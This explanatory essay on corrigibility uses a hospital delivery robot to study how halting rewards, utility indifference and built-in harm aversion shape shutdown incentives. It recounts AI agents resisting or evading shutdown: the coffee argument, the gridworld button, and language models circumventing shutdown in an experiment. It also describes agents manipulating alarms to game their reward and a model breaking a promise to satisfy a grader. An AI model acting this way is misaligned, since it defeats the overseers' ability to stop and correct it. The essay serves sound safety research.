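# Built-in rewards that make an AI system stop its task when people may be harmed

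## What a halting reward is and why a fixed bonus fails

Engineers often train an AI system by giving it a numerical score for good results, and the system learns to act in ways that earn a high score. If the score counts only finished work, nothing in it favours stopping when a person is in the way. A halting reward is a term in the score that favours stopping the system's primary task when continuing might hurt someone. It can be a bonus for stopping or a penalty for continuing. Either way, it depends on a trigger, which is a signal or estimate that harm is possible, such as an alarm or a camera-based estimate that a person is close.

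Take a hospital delivery robot. It carries medicines from the pharmacy to the wards and earns 10 points for each delivery. On one trip a child runs into the corridor ahead of it. Its designers gave it points for deliveries and for nothing else, so stopping for good scores 0, while a delivery that knocks the child over on the way still scores 10. (A real robot would probably have a separate brake as well. The example leaves that out in order to look at the score alone.)

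The 10 points are the robot's reward. Its policy is the rule, usually learned, by which it chooses an action in each situation, such as braking when a person is ahead. Outcomes are uncertain, so a policy's worth is an expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. An 80% chance of a delivery worth 10 has an expected value of 8. Discounting makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9 per minute, a delivery one minute away is worth 9 now, and one five minutes away is worth about 5.9. In his essay *If We Succeed* (2022), the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a reinforcement learning system, one that learns from trial and reward, as having a reward function and a discount factor and learning the policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards.

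### Reward in training and objective at run time

A system can use a score while it is learning or while it is running, and a halting reward behaves differently in the two cases. Russell describes problem-solving programs that are given a cost function and a goal and search for the lowest-cost sequence of actions that reaches the goal. A delivery robot of this kind would score its possible plans on every trip and carry out the best one, so changing the bonus in the morning would change how it drives that afternoon.

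Most modern systems learn their behaviour instead. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains that the reward function gives a neural network feedback during training, and that training amounts to a search through possible policies for one that earns a high reward. Once training ends, the robot may contain no copy of the reward, only the habits it learned. If braking for people earned it a bonus in thousands of simulated corridors, it will tend to brake for people, even without representing the bonus anywhere. Whether it also brakes for a child in a dinosaur costume depends on how that habit generalises, which can't be determined by calculations about the bonus.

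Some trained systems nevertheless seem to aim at the reward itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on language models from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. They trained two copies of the same model further on invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores the model's output. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task, and the other's that it rewards honesty. Both copies then faced a coding job that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Late in the run, the copy taught that finishing is rewarded broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy taught that honesty is rewarded. Earlier in the run, the figures were 40% and 24%. The run included no safety training, and a coding model is very different from a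 robot in a corridor. Still, more reinforcement learning had made the model's behavior depend more on what it believed the grader would reward. For a system like that, the size of a halting bonus could matter at run time much as it does for a planner.

The size of a reward also affects which habits a system learns. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that every reward term creates an incentive, and that badly scaled terms can produce high scores without success at the task. It advises engineers to track each component of the reward separately, because the total can look good even when the robot earns it in the wrong way.

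### Pauses, shutdowns and who starts them

A pause interrupts the task and lets the system resume afterwards, while a shutdown ends the system's run and loses much more reward. If the robot waits two minutes for the child to go by, discounting lowers the value of its delivery from 10 to 8.1, so it loses 1.9. If it shuts down, it loses the full 10, plus whatever it would have earned later in the run. Most of the theory concerns shutdown, although a child in a corridor usually requires only a pause.

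The two are easy to confuse, as a well-known test environment shows. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a miniature warehouse in which an agent, meaning a system that perceives and acts, must cross a narrow corridor to reach a goal worth 50 points. It loses 1 point at every step. In the corridor it often has to halt to avoid running into workers, which the paper represents with a tile that has a 50% chance of interrupting the agent. An interrupted agent stays on the tile until the episode ends and never reaches the goal, so what the paper calls an interruption is, in terms of reward, a shutdown. The agent can also take a longer path over a button that disables the interruption mechanism, and pressing the button is the highest-scoring policy.

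A system may stop because its own trigger fires, which requires it to recognise danger, or because a person orders it to, which requires it not to interfere with that person's means of stopping it. Philosophers and computer scientists have written more about the second kind of stop. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, asks for agents that shut down on request in specified circumstances, do not try to prevent such requests, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. He drops a condition common in earlier work, that an agent should never bring about its own shutdown, because encouraging a shutdown may be right for an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe. The hospital case supports him on a small scale, since a robot that notices its brakes failing ought to call for someone to switch it off.

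Stopping immediately is not always safe, whether the system or a person initiates the stop. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) ask what should happen when an agent receives a shutdown signal while it is constructing a building. If it lets go of its heavy machinery immediately, it may endanger people nearby. A halting reward therefore has to favour reaching a safe state, in which the stopped system endangers nobody. A delivery robot that stops across a fire exit, for example, is not in a safe state because it could block people's escape.

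### The arithmetic of a fixed bonus

Suppose the hospital's engineers give the robot a bonus B for stopping when an alarm sounds. Stopping ends the run. Assume first that the delivery is certain to succeed if the robot continues, and that it is the last of the day. When the alarm sounds, the robot earns 10 for continuing and B for stopping.

With B at 6, the robot ignores the alarm and drives on. With B at 12, it stops, but an alarm now scores higher than a delivery, even if the alarm is false or the robot caused it. At exactly 10, stopping and driving on score the same, so even this value gives the robot no reason in its score to stop for the child.

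Setting the halting reward too high is in one sense safer than setting it too low, but it makes the system less useful. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends deliberately designing systems whose goal is their own shutdown, partly because such a system would press its off-button if given access to it, and would have less reason to gather resources or resist control beforehand. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) calls an agent that seeks immediate shutdown fairly safe but not very useful, because it shuts down instead of working.

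The engineers might hope to settle on 10 and leave it there. But 10 was the right figure only for a certain delivery at the end of the day. Keep the bonus at 10 and vary the situation:

| When the alarm sounds | Value of going on | Effect of a bonus of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Last delivery, certain | 10 | Robot is indifferent |
| Last delivery, 80% chance of success | 8 | Robot prefers the alarm |
| Last delivery, certain but five minutes away, discount factor 0.9 | 5.9 | Robot prefers the alarm |
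| Three certain deliveries left, no discounting | 30 | Robot ignores the alarm |

The balancing value is what the robot expects to earn by continuing, which changes from minute to minute. A fixed bonus is therefore too small when the robot has a full day's work ahead, and too large when a delivery is going badly and the robot could stop just to collect the 10 points. Soares and colleagues make the same point with an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown, wins a fortune in a lottery, and then has a reason to prevent shutdown. The table also leaves out the danger to the child, so its figures would be the same if a coat on a chair had set off the alarm.

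One repair is to give no reward for deliveries after an alarm. Any positive B then makes the robot stop once the alarm has sounded, but its incentives before the alarm are still a problem. Soares and colleagues analysed a model of this kind in which the agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. If the programmers press the button, a fixed payoff for shutting down replaces the ordinary one. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent will give up some payoff to make a press less likely when the fixed payoff is too low, and to make a press more likely when it is too high.

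Suppose the robot's usual route has a 50% chance of an alarm. A second route has a 10% chance because most of its sensors are broken, but it is slower, so the delivery is worth 9 instead of 10. Let B be 6.

- Usual route: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8.
- Route with broken sensors: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 6 = 8.7.

For any B below 7.75, the robot takes the corridor where an alarm is least likely to sound for a child. If it could instead give up the same 1 point to raise the chance of an alarm to 90%, it would gain by doing so for any B above 10.25. Between those values neither manoeuvre gains the robot more than it gives up, so the bonus need not be perfect as long as manipulating the alarm requires giving up enough points. Soares and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the margin shrinks as manipulation gets easier. If the robot gives up 0.1 points for each manoeuvre instead of 1, the tolerable range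 runs only from about 9.78 to 10.03. A more capable system will presumably find manoeuvres that require giving up less, so the bonus has to be most exact for the systems that people most need to be able to stop.

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that the two theorems follow directly from maximising expected utility, so they don't depend on a special theory of shutdown. The same calculations would apply to any event that swaps one payoff for another.

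Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated this effect. An agent runs a car factory and earns 2 for each petrol car until the public presses a button to end petrol production. After that, each petrol car earns it −2, and electric cars are the better choice. In any time step, the agent can divert a tenth of its output into lobbying for an earlier or later press. Holtman varied the reward for an electric car after the press and found that the agent lobbied for delay at 1.5 and below, and for an earlier press at 2.5 and above. Of the seven values he tried, only 2.0 produced no lobbying. He also points out that the designers must build in this balance before the agent starts, because if people choose the figure when they press the button, the agent has a reason to lobby over it. He pursues a design in which the agent computes the balance itself at the moment of the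 press. This makes the bonus a compensatory reward, equal to what the system expected to earn by continuing.

### Why a task-driven system tends to resist a stop

When B is zero, there is no halting reward, and the system has an incentive to resist being stopped. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, explained why using a chess robot. The robot can't play chess once it is turned off, so it gives a very low value to any action that lets this happen and will act to prevent it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes Russell's version: "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". Staying on is an instrumental goal because it helps a system fetch the coffee or do nearly anything else it might be working towards.

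Russell has also put the argument as a small decision problem, which *Fetch The Coffee!* reproduces. An agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching it off, and the agent has a button that disables the human. The optimal policy includes pressing the button, even though the agent has no hatred or survival instinct. Any chance of being switched off is enough, because pressing the button loses no reward. If a nurse has a 1% chance of switching off the delivery robot before its last delivery, the robot loses 0.1 points on average, so it gains from any preventive step that reduces its reward by less than that. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) states the general rule that an optimal agent resists immediate shutdown whenever continuing has strictly higher expected value.

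Thorstad objects that this argument doesn't show what a system with several goals will do on balance. Staying on can serve one goal while damaging another, such as respect for what people want, so the conclusion doesn't follow until someone specifies the goals and their weights. His logic is right. If the robot loses 100 points for hitting a child, driving on no longer earns the highest score. But a robot rewarded only for deliveries has no such second goal, and a halting reward is an attempt to give it one.

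The evidence from language models fits the coffee argument reasonably well. Thorstad recounts an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models got round the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced that rate to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* traced similar behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro to a misguided attempt to finish the task, and the behaviour stopped when the prompt gave compliance priority.

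There are five competing proposals for replacing a fixed bonus. Designers could build in an aversion to harming people, give the system exactly the reward it loses by stopping, keep it uncertain enough about its goals to defer to humans, rank stopping above any amount of task reward, or handle stopping outside the reward altogether. Advocates of these proposals disagree about whether a system can recognise harm without constant false stops, whether it will manipulate the trigger, and whether indifference to being shut down is enough to make a system safe.

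## Building in an aversion to harming people

A fixed bonus rewards the system for stopping. Designers could instead penalize it for hurting people and let it stop whenever stopping avoids the penalty with the least loss of other reward. This removes two faults of the fixed bonus. The hospital robot gets no reward for stopping, so it has no reason to seek out alarms, and the penalty grows with the danger, so the robot no longer treats a child in the corridor the same as a coat on a chair. A robot with such an aversion would also brake when nobody is watching, such as at three in the morning on a ward where no nurse is near a stop button.

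The best argument for hard-wiring the aversion, so that later learning can't change it, comes from the brains of animals and people. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a theory by Steven Byrnes, who researches how to give brain-like AI good motives. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which can learn almost anything from experience, and a mostly hard-wired steering subsystem, which supplies the goals and rewards that shape the learning. An AI system with the same division could learn new skills for years while its aversion to hurting people stayed the same.

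*Endogenous alignment* (2026) argues that adults can use rewards and punishments to teach children to say please and stop hitting because children already have instincts that make them teachable. If that is right, designers have to build similar instincts into an AI system before rewards and punishments will work on it.

### LeCun's guardrail costs

The most definite design of this kind comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Meta. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), he describes a system that plans before it acts. A world model, which is a learned simulator, predicts the states that a sequence of actions would lead to. A task objective measures how far the result falls short of the goal. Guardrail objectives, which stay fixed for the life of the system, add a cost for unsafe states. The system then carries out the sequence with the lowest total. For a plan of n actions,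 this comes to:

total cost = T(sₙ) + G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(sₙ)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the predicted states after each action, T is the task cost and G is the sum of the guardrail costs. T appears only once because the task depends on where the plan ends. G covers every step because knocking someone over on the way to the ward is harmful even if the robot gets there.

For the hospital robot, let T be the reward it loses compared with an immediate delivery, which is worth 10, and let G be a penalty of 100 points for hitting a person. A child runs into the corridor. The world model predicts a 30% chance of a collision if the robot keeps its speed, and a 2% chance if it slows down and arrives a minute late.

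| Plan | Task cost | Average guardrail cost | Average total | Worst-case total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| Slow down, arrive one minute late | 1 | 2 | 3 | 101 |
| Wait two minutes | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Shut down | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The robot waits, as its designers would want. They don't have to tell it whether to pause or shut down, because it can tell from the same calculation that a two-minute wait is enough.

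But the robot still weighs the penalty for hitting someone against the reward for its delivery. If the child is standing well to one side and the chance of a collision is 1%, driving on lowers the expected reward by 1 and waiting lowers it by 1.9, so the robot drives past at full speed. It accepts any risk below 1.9%. Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 lowers that threshold to 0.19% without removing it, and a larger delivery reward raises it again. If the delivery reward and the penalty were both 100, the robot would accept a risk of up to 19% to avoid the same two-minute wait.

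LeCun notes that the planner can minimise the worst-case cost instead of the average. Any plan that could hit someone then has a cost of at least 100, however small the chance. This protects the child standing to one side, but a robot that planned this way would make very few deliveries, because a child might come out of any of a hospital's many doors.

LeCun wants systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". His planner does use its objective at run time, but two parts of his design are learned. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that the hard-wired cost covers immediate discomfort, such as damage to the system or a broken behavioural rule, while a trainable module called the critic predicts what that cost will be later. In slides from a physics colloquium, LeCun (2022) describes training a fast policy to copy the planner's best actions,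 so that the system can act without planning. A robot driving on that policy no longer computes the guardrail cost, so it brakes for the child only if it has learned to.

### Parental instincts and an experiment on rats

In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, made a proposal that sounds much like LeCun's. In a speech reported by Rogelberg (2025) in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'*, he argued that a smart AI agent will quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. He wanted developers to give AI systems maternal instincts because the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He expected the instinct to last because most caring AI "mothers" would not want people to die and so would not want to remove the instinct.

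LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of what he had advocated for years. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, his guardrails would include subservience to humans, empathy, and many simple rules, such as "Don't run people over" and not swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. He compared these guardrails to the instincts evolution gave parents.

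The two proposals differ more than LeCun's reply suggests. Hinton said that keeping machines permanently subservient won't work, while LeCun lists subservience among his guardrails. Hinton relies on the system wanting to keep its instinct, whereas LeCun puts the cost in a part of the system that learning can't change. Hinton also doesn't say how to build the instinct, while LeCun at least specifies where the cost goes and how the planner uses it. Both take parental care as their model, but *What can we learn from parent-child alignment for AI* points out that evolution's solution is "not fail-safe", since some parents neglect or abuse their children.

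A built-in aversion to harming others can interrupt reward-seeking, even in rats. In *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats* (2020), Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues let rats choose between two levers that gave food, then made each rat's preferred lever also shock a rat in the next compartment. As a group, the rats used that lever less. Nine of the 24 changed their choices by a statistically significant amount, and a few left many trials unfinished, giving up the food they would have earned.

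The aversion also had limits. Rats still moved away from the harmful lever when it gave two pellets and the harmless one gave one, but not when it gave three. Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues also found no significant change in rats that had never been shocked themselves, or in rats that had gone through about 480 extra training trials. They took the second result to mean that social consequences affect a habit less as it grows stronger. If something similar holds for learned policies, adding an aversion to a robot after years of fast deliveries may change its behavior little.

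### An agent that breaks a vat to free someone

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, built a small artificial version of such an aversion and removed parts of it to see which ones mattered. Their test is based on a Chinese story about Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a large water vat to save a child who had fallen in. An agent moves through a grid of 35 squares towards a goal. It earns 1.00 for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 at every step. If it walks into a vat, it is trapped there until the episode ends. It can smash every vat next to it in a single action. In some layouts, a person who never moves is stuck in one of the vats. The environment neither rewards the agent for freeing the person nor penalises it for breaking a vat.

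Any concern for the person must therefore come from values the agent imagines for itself. The agent starts with N random reward functions, each of which assigns numbers between 0 and 1 to its possible situations and actions. For each function i, it keeps an estimate Qᵢ(s, a) of the reward it could collect by taking action a in state s if that function were the real one. It updates all these estimates from its actual moves around the grid. Each function is arbitrary, but together the estimates measure how much the agent can still do. An agent in a vat has low values under most of the functions because it can collect only what the vat's own square offers, while a free agent can walk to wherever the numbers are high.

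Tong and colleagues then compare each action with doing nothing, written ∅, in two ways:

- Side-effect penalty = the average over i of |min(0, Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅))|
- Empathy term = the average over i of Qᵢ(s_other, a) − Qᵢ(s_other, ∅)

The side-effect penalty counts only losses. Smashing an empty vat rules out every later state in which that vat is whole, and some of the random functions gave those states high numbers. For the empathy term, the agent puts the other person's situation, s_other, into its own estimates. Suppose that they average 3 for someone in a vat and 8 for someone who has just got out. Smashing the vat then adds 5 to the empathy term, and a detour of ten steps costs only 0.1. (These values are invented to show the mechanism.)

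The agent learns from all three parts together:

total reward = (task reward − α × side-effect penalty + β × empathy term) ÷ ((α + β) / 2)

The weights α and β set the strength of the two motives. If they are equal, the division leaves both motives at full strength and reduces the task reward to 1/α of its size, so the goal is worth 0.05 when the weight is 20. Tong and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 20 and found little difference in most layouts. With a weight of 1, however, the agent smashed empty vats to shorten its route.

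The table gives results for four of the six layouts, averaged over the last 100 episodes of training. A rate of 1.000 means that every vat survived or every person got out.

| Layout | Rate | Task reward only | Plus side-effect penalty | Plus empathy term | Plus both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BasicVat: empty vat on the short route | Vats left whole | 0.038 | 0.995 | 0.007 | 0.992 |
| BasicHuman: person in a vat on the short route | People freed | 0.987 | 0.003 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
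| SideHuman: person in a vat off the route | People freed | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| SmashAndDetour: person off the route, empty vats nearby | People freed | 0.035 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

SideHuman is the most informative layout because the agent has to leave its route to help. The agent never did so with the task reward alone, but it freed the person in 99.8% of episodes with the empathy term. Empathy DQN, an earlier method that evaluates the other person's situation by the agent's own task, did poorly wherever a rescue required a detour.

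General caution may not protect people. In BasicHuman, the agent with only a task reward freed the person from the vat 98.7% of the time, purely because the vat was in its way. Adding only the side-effect penalty cut that to 0.3%, because the agent had learned to leave things as they were, including the person in the vat. A halting reward that only discourages disturbance could likewise lead a robot to leave someone pinned against a wall by its trolley.

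The experiment used one toy world, where the agent sees every square and the person never moves, and the rates were measured on the same layouts the agent trained on. The agent's task was also to go and rescue somebody, so the experiment didn't test whether it would stop for a person. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their environment is too simple and that their mechanism doesn't depend on the agent understanding human morality.

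A bigger problem is that the agent estimates harm to people from harm to itself. It can tell that a vat is bad for a person only because vats are bad for the agent. A steel delivery robot loses almost nothing when it bumps into a child, so from its own experience it would estimate the harm of a collision as close to zero. Designers would have to tell it what hurts people, which would mean writing guardrails again.

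### Seeing that someone is in need

A robot that recognises the child's danger may still not stop unless its rewards give it a reason to. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) tests a simple version of this idea in simulated agents. Each agent has an energy level to maintain, and a quantity called its drive measures how far it is from the desired level. The agent is rewarded only when its drive falls. In the simplest world, one agent has food and the other can't reach any. At each step, the agent with the food either eats it or passes it across. The episode ends if either agent stays low on energy for ten steps.

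When the first agent could see its partner's energy level but had no stake in it, it hardly ever shared, and its partner soon ran out. Yoshida and Man then coupled the two, so that the first agent's drive became its own plus half of its partner's:

D = D_own + 0.5 × D_partner

Now it passed food, and both agents stayed supplied. The same pattern held in two larger worlds where the agents could move. In one version, the agent had to infer its partner's state from an outward expression. Pairs survived for about 350 steps if the agent could only read the expression, about 2,150 if its drive was coupled to its partner's, and up to about 2,800 with both.

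Perception still affected how well the agent helped. An agent with a coupled drive that couldn't see its partner's state passed food more or less indiscriminately. A hospital robot with the same problem would stop at every corner in case somebody was there. A better camera would help that robot a great deal, but it wouldn't make a robot rewarded only for deliveries any more likely to stop for people.

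*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if they cooperate. A parameter λ sets how much weight a player gives to the other's payoff, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). At λ = 0, learning to predict the other player didn't produce cooperation. Players cooperated when their values of λ were high and roughly equal, but when the values were very unequal, the less concerned player exploited the other. Visitors could similarly exploit a delivery robot once they find out that it always gives way, though that would be a much smaller problem than an injured child.

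### Whether anyone can write the drive

In these experiments, the programmers could include another agent's welfare in the score because the simulation represented it as a number or as a position on a grid. Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to do this for real people. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he examines the paper in which LeCun first set out his design. LeCun calls the hard-wired module the intrinsic cost, and suggests that it include pain, hunger and curiosity, as well as pleasure in human company and discomfort at human suffering.

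Byrnes objects that some of these drives work against human control. If a robot is penalized for having a low battery and people might not recharge it, it has a reason to secure its own power supply. He argues that leaving out hunger, pain and curiosity wouldn't solve this, because a system may need curiosity to learn at all, and because other goals, even designing a better solar cell, also give it reasons to seek control. He also doesn't think treating AI systems well would be enough. Hungry, curious people make good colleagues because they are also kind and respect norms. A sociopath has the same hunger and curiosity but doesn't return kindness for its own sake.

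The drives for kindness would have to outweigh the others, but LeCun's paper describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes works out a more detailed version. People watch video from a robot and rate each frame for joy, pain, praise and human company. Engineers train a neural network to predict the ratings, then freeze it and install it in the cost module. If an AI system strapped people to beds and kept them on heroin drips until they thanked it, the network might well give the scene the highest ratings for joy, praise and company, and zero for pain.

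A real system might never do anything so grotesque, but the example shows why learned scores are risky. The frozen network has to score scenes unlike any in its training, and the critic has to score plans unlike any the system has tried, so both will make mistakes. A planner that searches for the lowest cost will tend to find those mistakes, because a dangerous plan with a mistakenly low cost ranks as an excellent one. LeCun wants the module kept unchanged to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour, but this also preserves its errors.

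Even a rule that seems easy to write by hand, such as "Don't run people over", has this difficulty. The robot must first recognise a person, and engineers usually rely on a trained network for that. If the network misses people in dim light, the planner will treat dim corridors as having no guardrail penalty.

In LeCun's defence, many low-level rules need much less. A speed limit near obstacles depends on distances that a sensor can measure, whether the obstacle is a child or a coat. A delivery robot also chooses among a small number of routes and speeds, so its planner can find far fewer mistakes to exploit than the systems Byrnes has in mind, which could invent new technology. Byrnes's objection is strong against an empathy guardrail in a very capable AI system but fairly weak against a speed limit in a corridor. However, speed limits cover only the dangers somebody thought of, and they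 wouldn't stop a robot from parking across a fire exit.

Byrnes doesn't think the problem is hopeless, since most human brains contain some working solution to it. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he considers two human drives as starting points. Sympathy Reward makes a person feel good when a friend feels good and bad when the friend suffers. He expects that this drive alone would lead a powerful system back to the heroin drips. Approval Reward makes a person want others to think well of them, and it develops into pride, honesty and respect for what other people want.

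Byrnes also worries that the system will draw its "moral circle" in the wrong place, by ignoring some people or by caring about objects. A hospital robot could stop for a teddy bear but not for a child in a dinosaur costume. Pride and honesty might also last only while there is some chance of getting caught, which a very capable system might not face. But he notes that people sometimes act to be worthy of a fictional character, who will never catch them. He leans towards optimism on some of these points but calls the whole problem unsolved.

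### From a trained penalty to a motive

Most current systems have no planner that engineers could add a guardrail cost to, so engineers can only penalise harm during training and hope that the system develops an aversion to it.

Suppose designers penalise the hospital robot in simulation whenever its bumper touches a person. It might learn to avoid hurting people. It might equally learn to avoid pressure on its bumper, or to keep away from nurses' uniforms, because most of the people in the simulation wore them. Or it might learn to avoid penalties, and so drive carefully when it expects to be scored. A robot that had learned any of these would behave perfectly in the simulated corridors. A child lying on the floor, below the height of the bumper, would reveal a robot that avoids only bumper pressure. A visitor in ordinary clothes would reveal one that avoids only uniforms, and an empty ward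 at night might reveal one that avoids only penalties.

The grader experiment by Højmark and colleagues suggests that the last possibility is plausible. Tong's results can't show whether the vat agent wants the person to be free or has learned to break any vat with a figure in it, because either kind of agent would score 0.998.

The exact motive may not matter. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that safe motives needn't resemble human ones, as long as they produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs that the system actually meets, meaning those that give it a chance to go rogue. By this argument, if the hospital robot avoids warm, moving shapes, it protects the child as well as a robot that cares about children would, provided that every child it meets is warm and moving. Engineers then have the more modest job of finding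 situations in which the learned motive and the intended one lead to different behaviour, and training the system on those.

The reply works best for a system with limited options. Carlsmith concedes that it doesn't deal with every standard worry, including the "nearest unblocked strategy". In that case, a system with long-term goals obeys a prohibition but finds the closest alternative that the prohibition doesn't cover. For example, a robot that has learned never to drive at people, but is still trying to deliver on time, could clear the corridor by setting off the fire alarm.

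## Compensating the system exactly for what stopping costs it

A robot with an aversion to harming people still gains reward by finishing its delivery, so it might set off the fire alarm to clear a corridor. Another approach tries to make the robot indifferent between stopping and continuing by giving it a compensatory reward for stopping that always equals what it would have gained by continuing. The robot would then gain nothing by avoiding or causing an alarm, and nobody would have to teach it what harm is. A fixed bonus can't do this because the compensation has to change with the value of continuing.

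### Utility indifference

The method began with a thought experiment in *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010). Nobody fully understands an AI system's motives, so a person stands ready to detonate explosives that would destroy it if it turned against people. A very capable system that planned to do this would first take control of the detonator or the person. But if it valued its own destruction exactly as much as success, taking the detonator would bring no benefit and would add a step that could fail, so the system would most likely leave it alone.

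To arrange this, designers need access to the system's utility function, which scores every possible outcome, but they don't need to understand it. Let u be that function, and let X be an event that may or may not happen, such as the explosion. Consider all the ways the world could continue from one particular history. U₁ is their average utility if X happens, and U₀ is their average utility if it doesn't. Armstrong replaces u with a new function v:

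- v = u, if X doesn't happen
- v = u − U₁ + U₀, if X happens

The average of v over the worlds where X happens is U₁ − U₁ + U₀ = U₀, which is also its average over the worlds where X doesn't happen. The system expects the same utility either way, so it has no reason to make X more or less likely.

The system must still do something sensible when the alarm sounds. Soares and colleagues therefore gave it two goals. A normal utility, U_N, scores its ordinary work, and a shutdown utility, U_S, scores how well it shuts down. Let a be the action it takes before anyone decides whether to press the button. Its overall utility is:

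- U_N, if nobody presses the button
- U_S + f(a), if somebody presses it

The correction term f(a) is:

f(a) = (expected U_N if nobody presses, given a) − (expected U_S if somebody presses, given a)

The first part of the compensation is a bonus for the work the system loses by shutting down, so the system has no reason to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed. The second part cancels the reward it expects for shutting down, which would otherwise give it a reason to get the button pressed.

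Suppose the hospital robot's shutdown utility is 3 for stopping clear of doorways and −5 for blocking a fire exit or driving on. On its usual route, its expected utility is 10 if no alarm sounds and 3 if one does, because it will then stop properly. The correction is therefore 10 − 3 = 7. Once the alarm sounds, stopping clear of doorways is worth 3 + 7 = 10, while blocking a fire exit or driving on is worth −5 + 7 = 2. The correction adds the same 7 to every response, so it doesn't change which response is best, and the robot still reaches a safe state.

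The robot also has the slower route with broken sensors, where the delivery is worth 9 and an alarm is less likely. There the correction is 9 − 3 = 6, and the two routes compare as follows:

- Usual route, 50% chance of an alarm: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10.
- Route with broken sensors, 10% chance of an alarm: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 9 = 9.

With a fixed bonus of 6, the robot took the route with the broken sensors. With exact compensation, it takes the usual route, because the chance of an alarm no longer affects how the routes compare. The robot now has shutdown indifference, which means it gives up nothing to cause or prevent its own shutdown. The same method works for pauses. For a two-minute wait, the robot receives the 1.9 points it loses by waiting.

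Compensation can also stop a system from manipulating events other than its own shutdown. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks to people wearing them. The robot loses 1 point if it asks to see identification or if a human spot check finds a mistake, and gains 1 point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Judging guests by their looks earns it about 0.50 points per guest, but giving everyone a wristband, including teenagers, earns about 0.99. A corrective reward, given when the robot moves from the door to the bar, cancels the gain from the extra wristbands, so the robot goes back to judging by looks.

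### Planning as though no alarm will sound

Before an alarm, a compensated robot behaves exactly like one that cares only about deliveries and is sure that no alarm will sound. Soares and colleagues prove this for their design, and Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate a similar result with a coin toss. If an agent gets a fixed payoff on heads whatever it has bet, it will bet on tails at any odds. It does so even though it knows the coin could land heads, because its bet affects its payoff only if the coin lands tails.

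Exact compensation can make the robot plan badly. Suppose it is carrying a drug that a patient needs. It can deliver the drug itself, which is worth 10, but must use a corridor where there is a 50% chance that an alarm will stop it. Or it can hand the drug to a nurse who is certain to deliver it, which is worth 9. If only drugs that arrive count, the corridor is worth 5 on average, so the nurse is the better choice. But the compensated robot values the corridor at 10, because it receives the same reward if the alarm stops it. It therefore takes the corridor and fails to deliver the drug half the time.

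Soares and colleagues found a stranger distortion, in which an agent gains by arranging its own shutdown. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected normal utility without a press is 10. The agent receives that amount as compensation when the button is pressed, so it gets 10 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Building the arm is therefore worth 10 rather than 5, even though the arm has no effect on the coin.

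Soares and colleagues compare this to the philosopher David Lewis's criticism of evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Lewis called that "an irrational policy of managing the news".

Suppose the door of the hospital ward is locked on half the robot's trips, making those deliveries worthless. A robot that sets off the alarm whenever it finds the door locked would value every trip at 10. It would also have a reason to disable an alarm that tended to sound on its best trips. If it couldn't reach the alarm, it could commit itself to doing damage after bad luck so that people would shut it down. A compensatory reward that looks perfectly balanced can therefore lead to trigger gaming.

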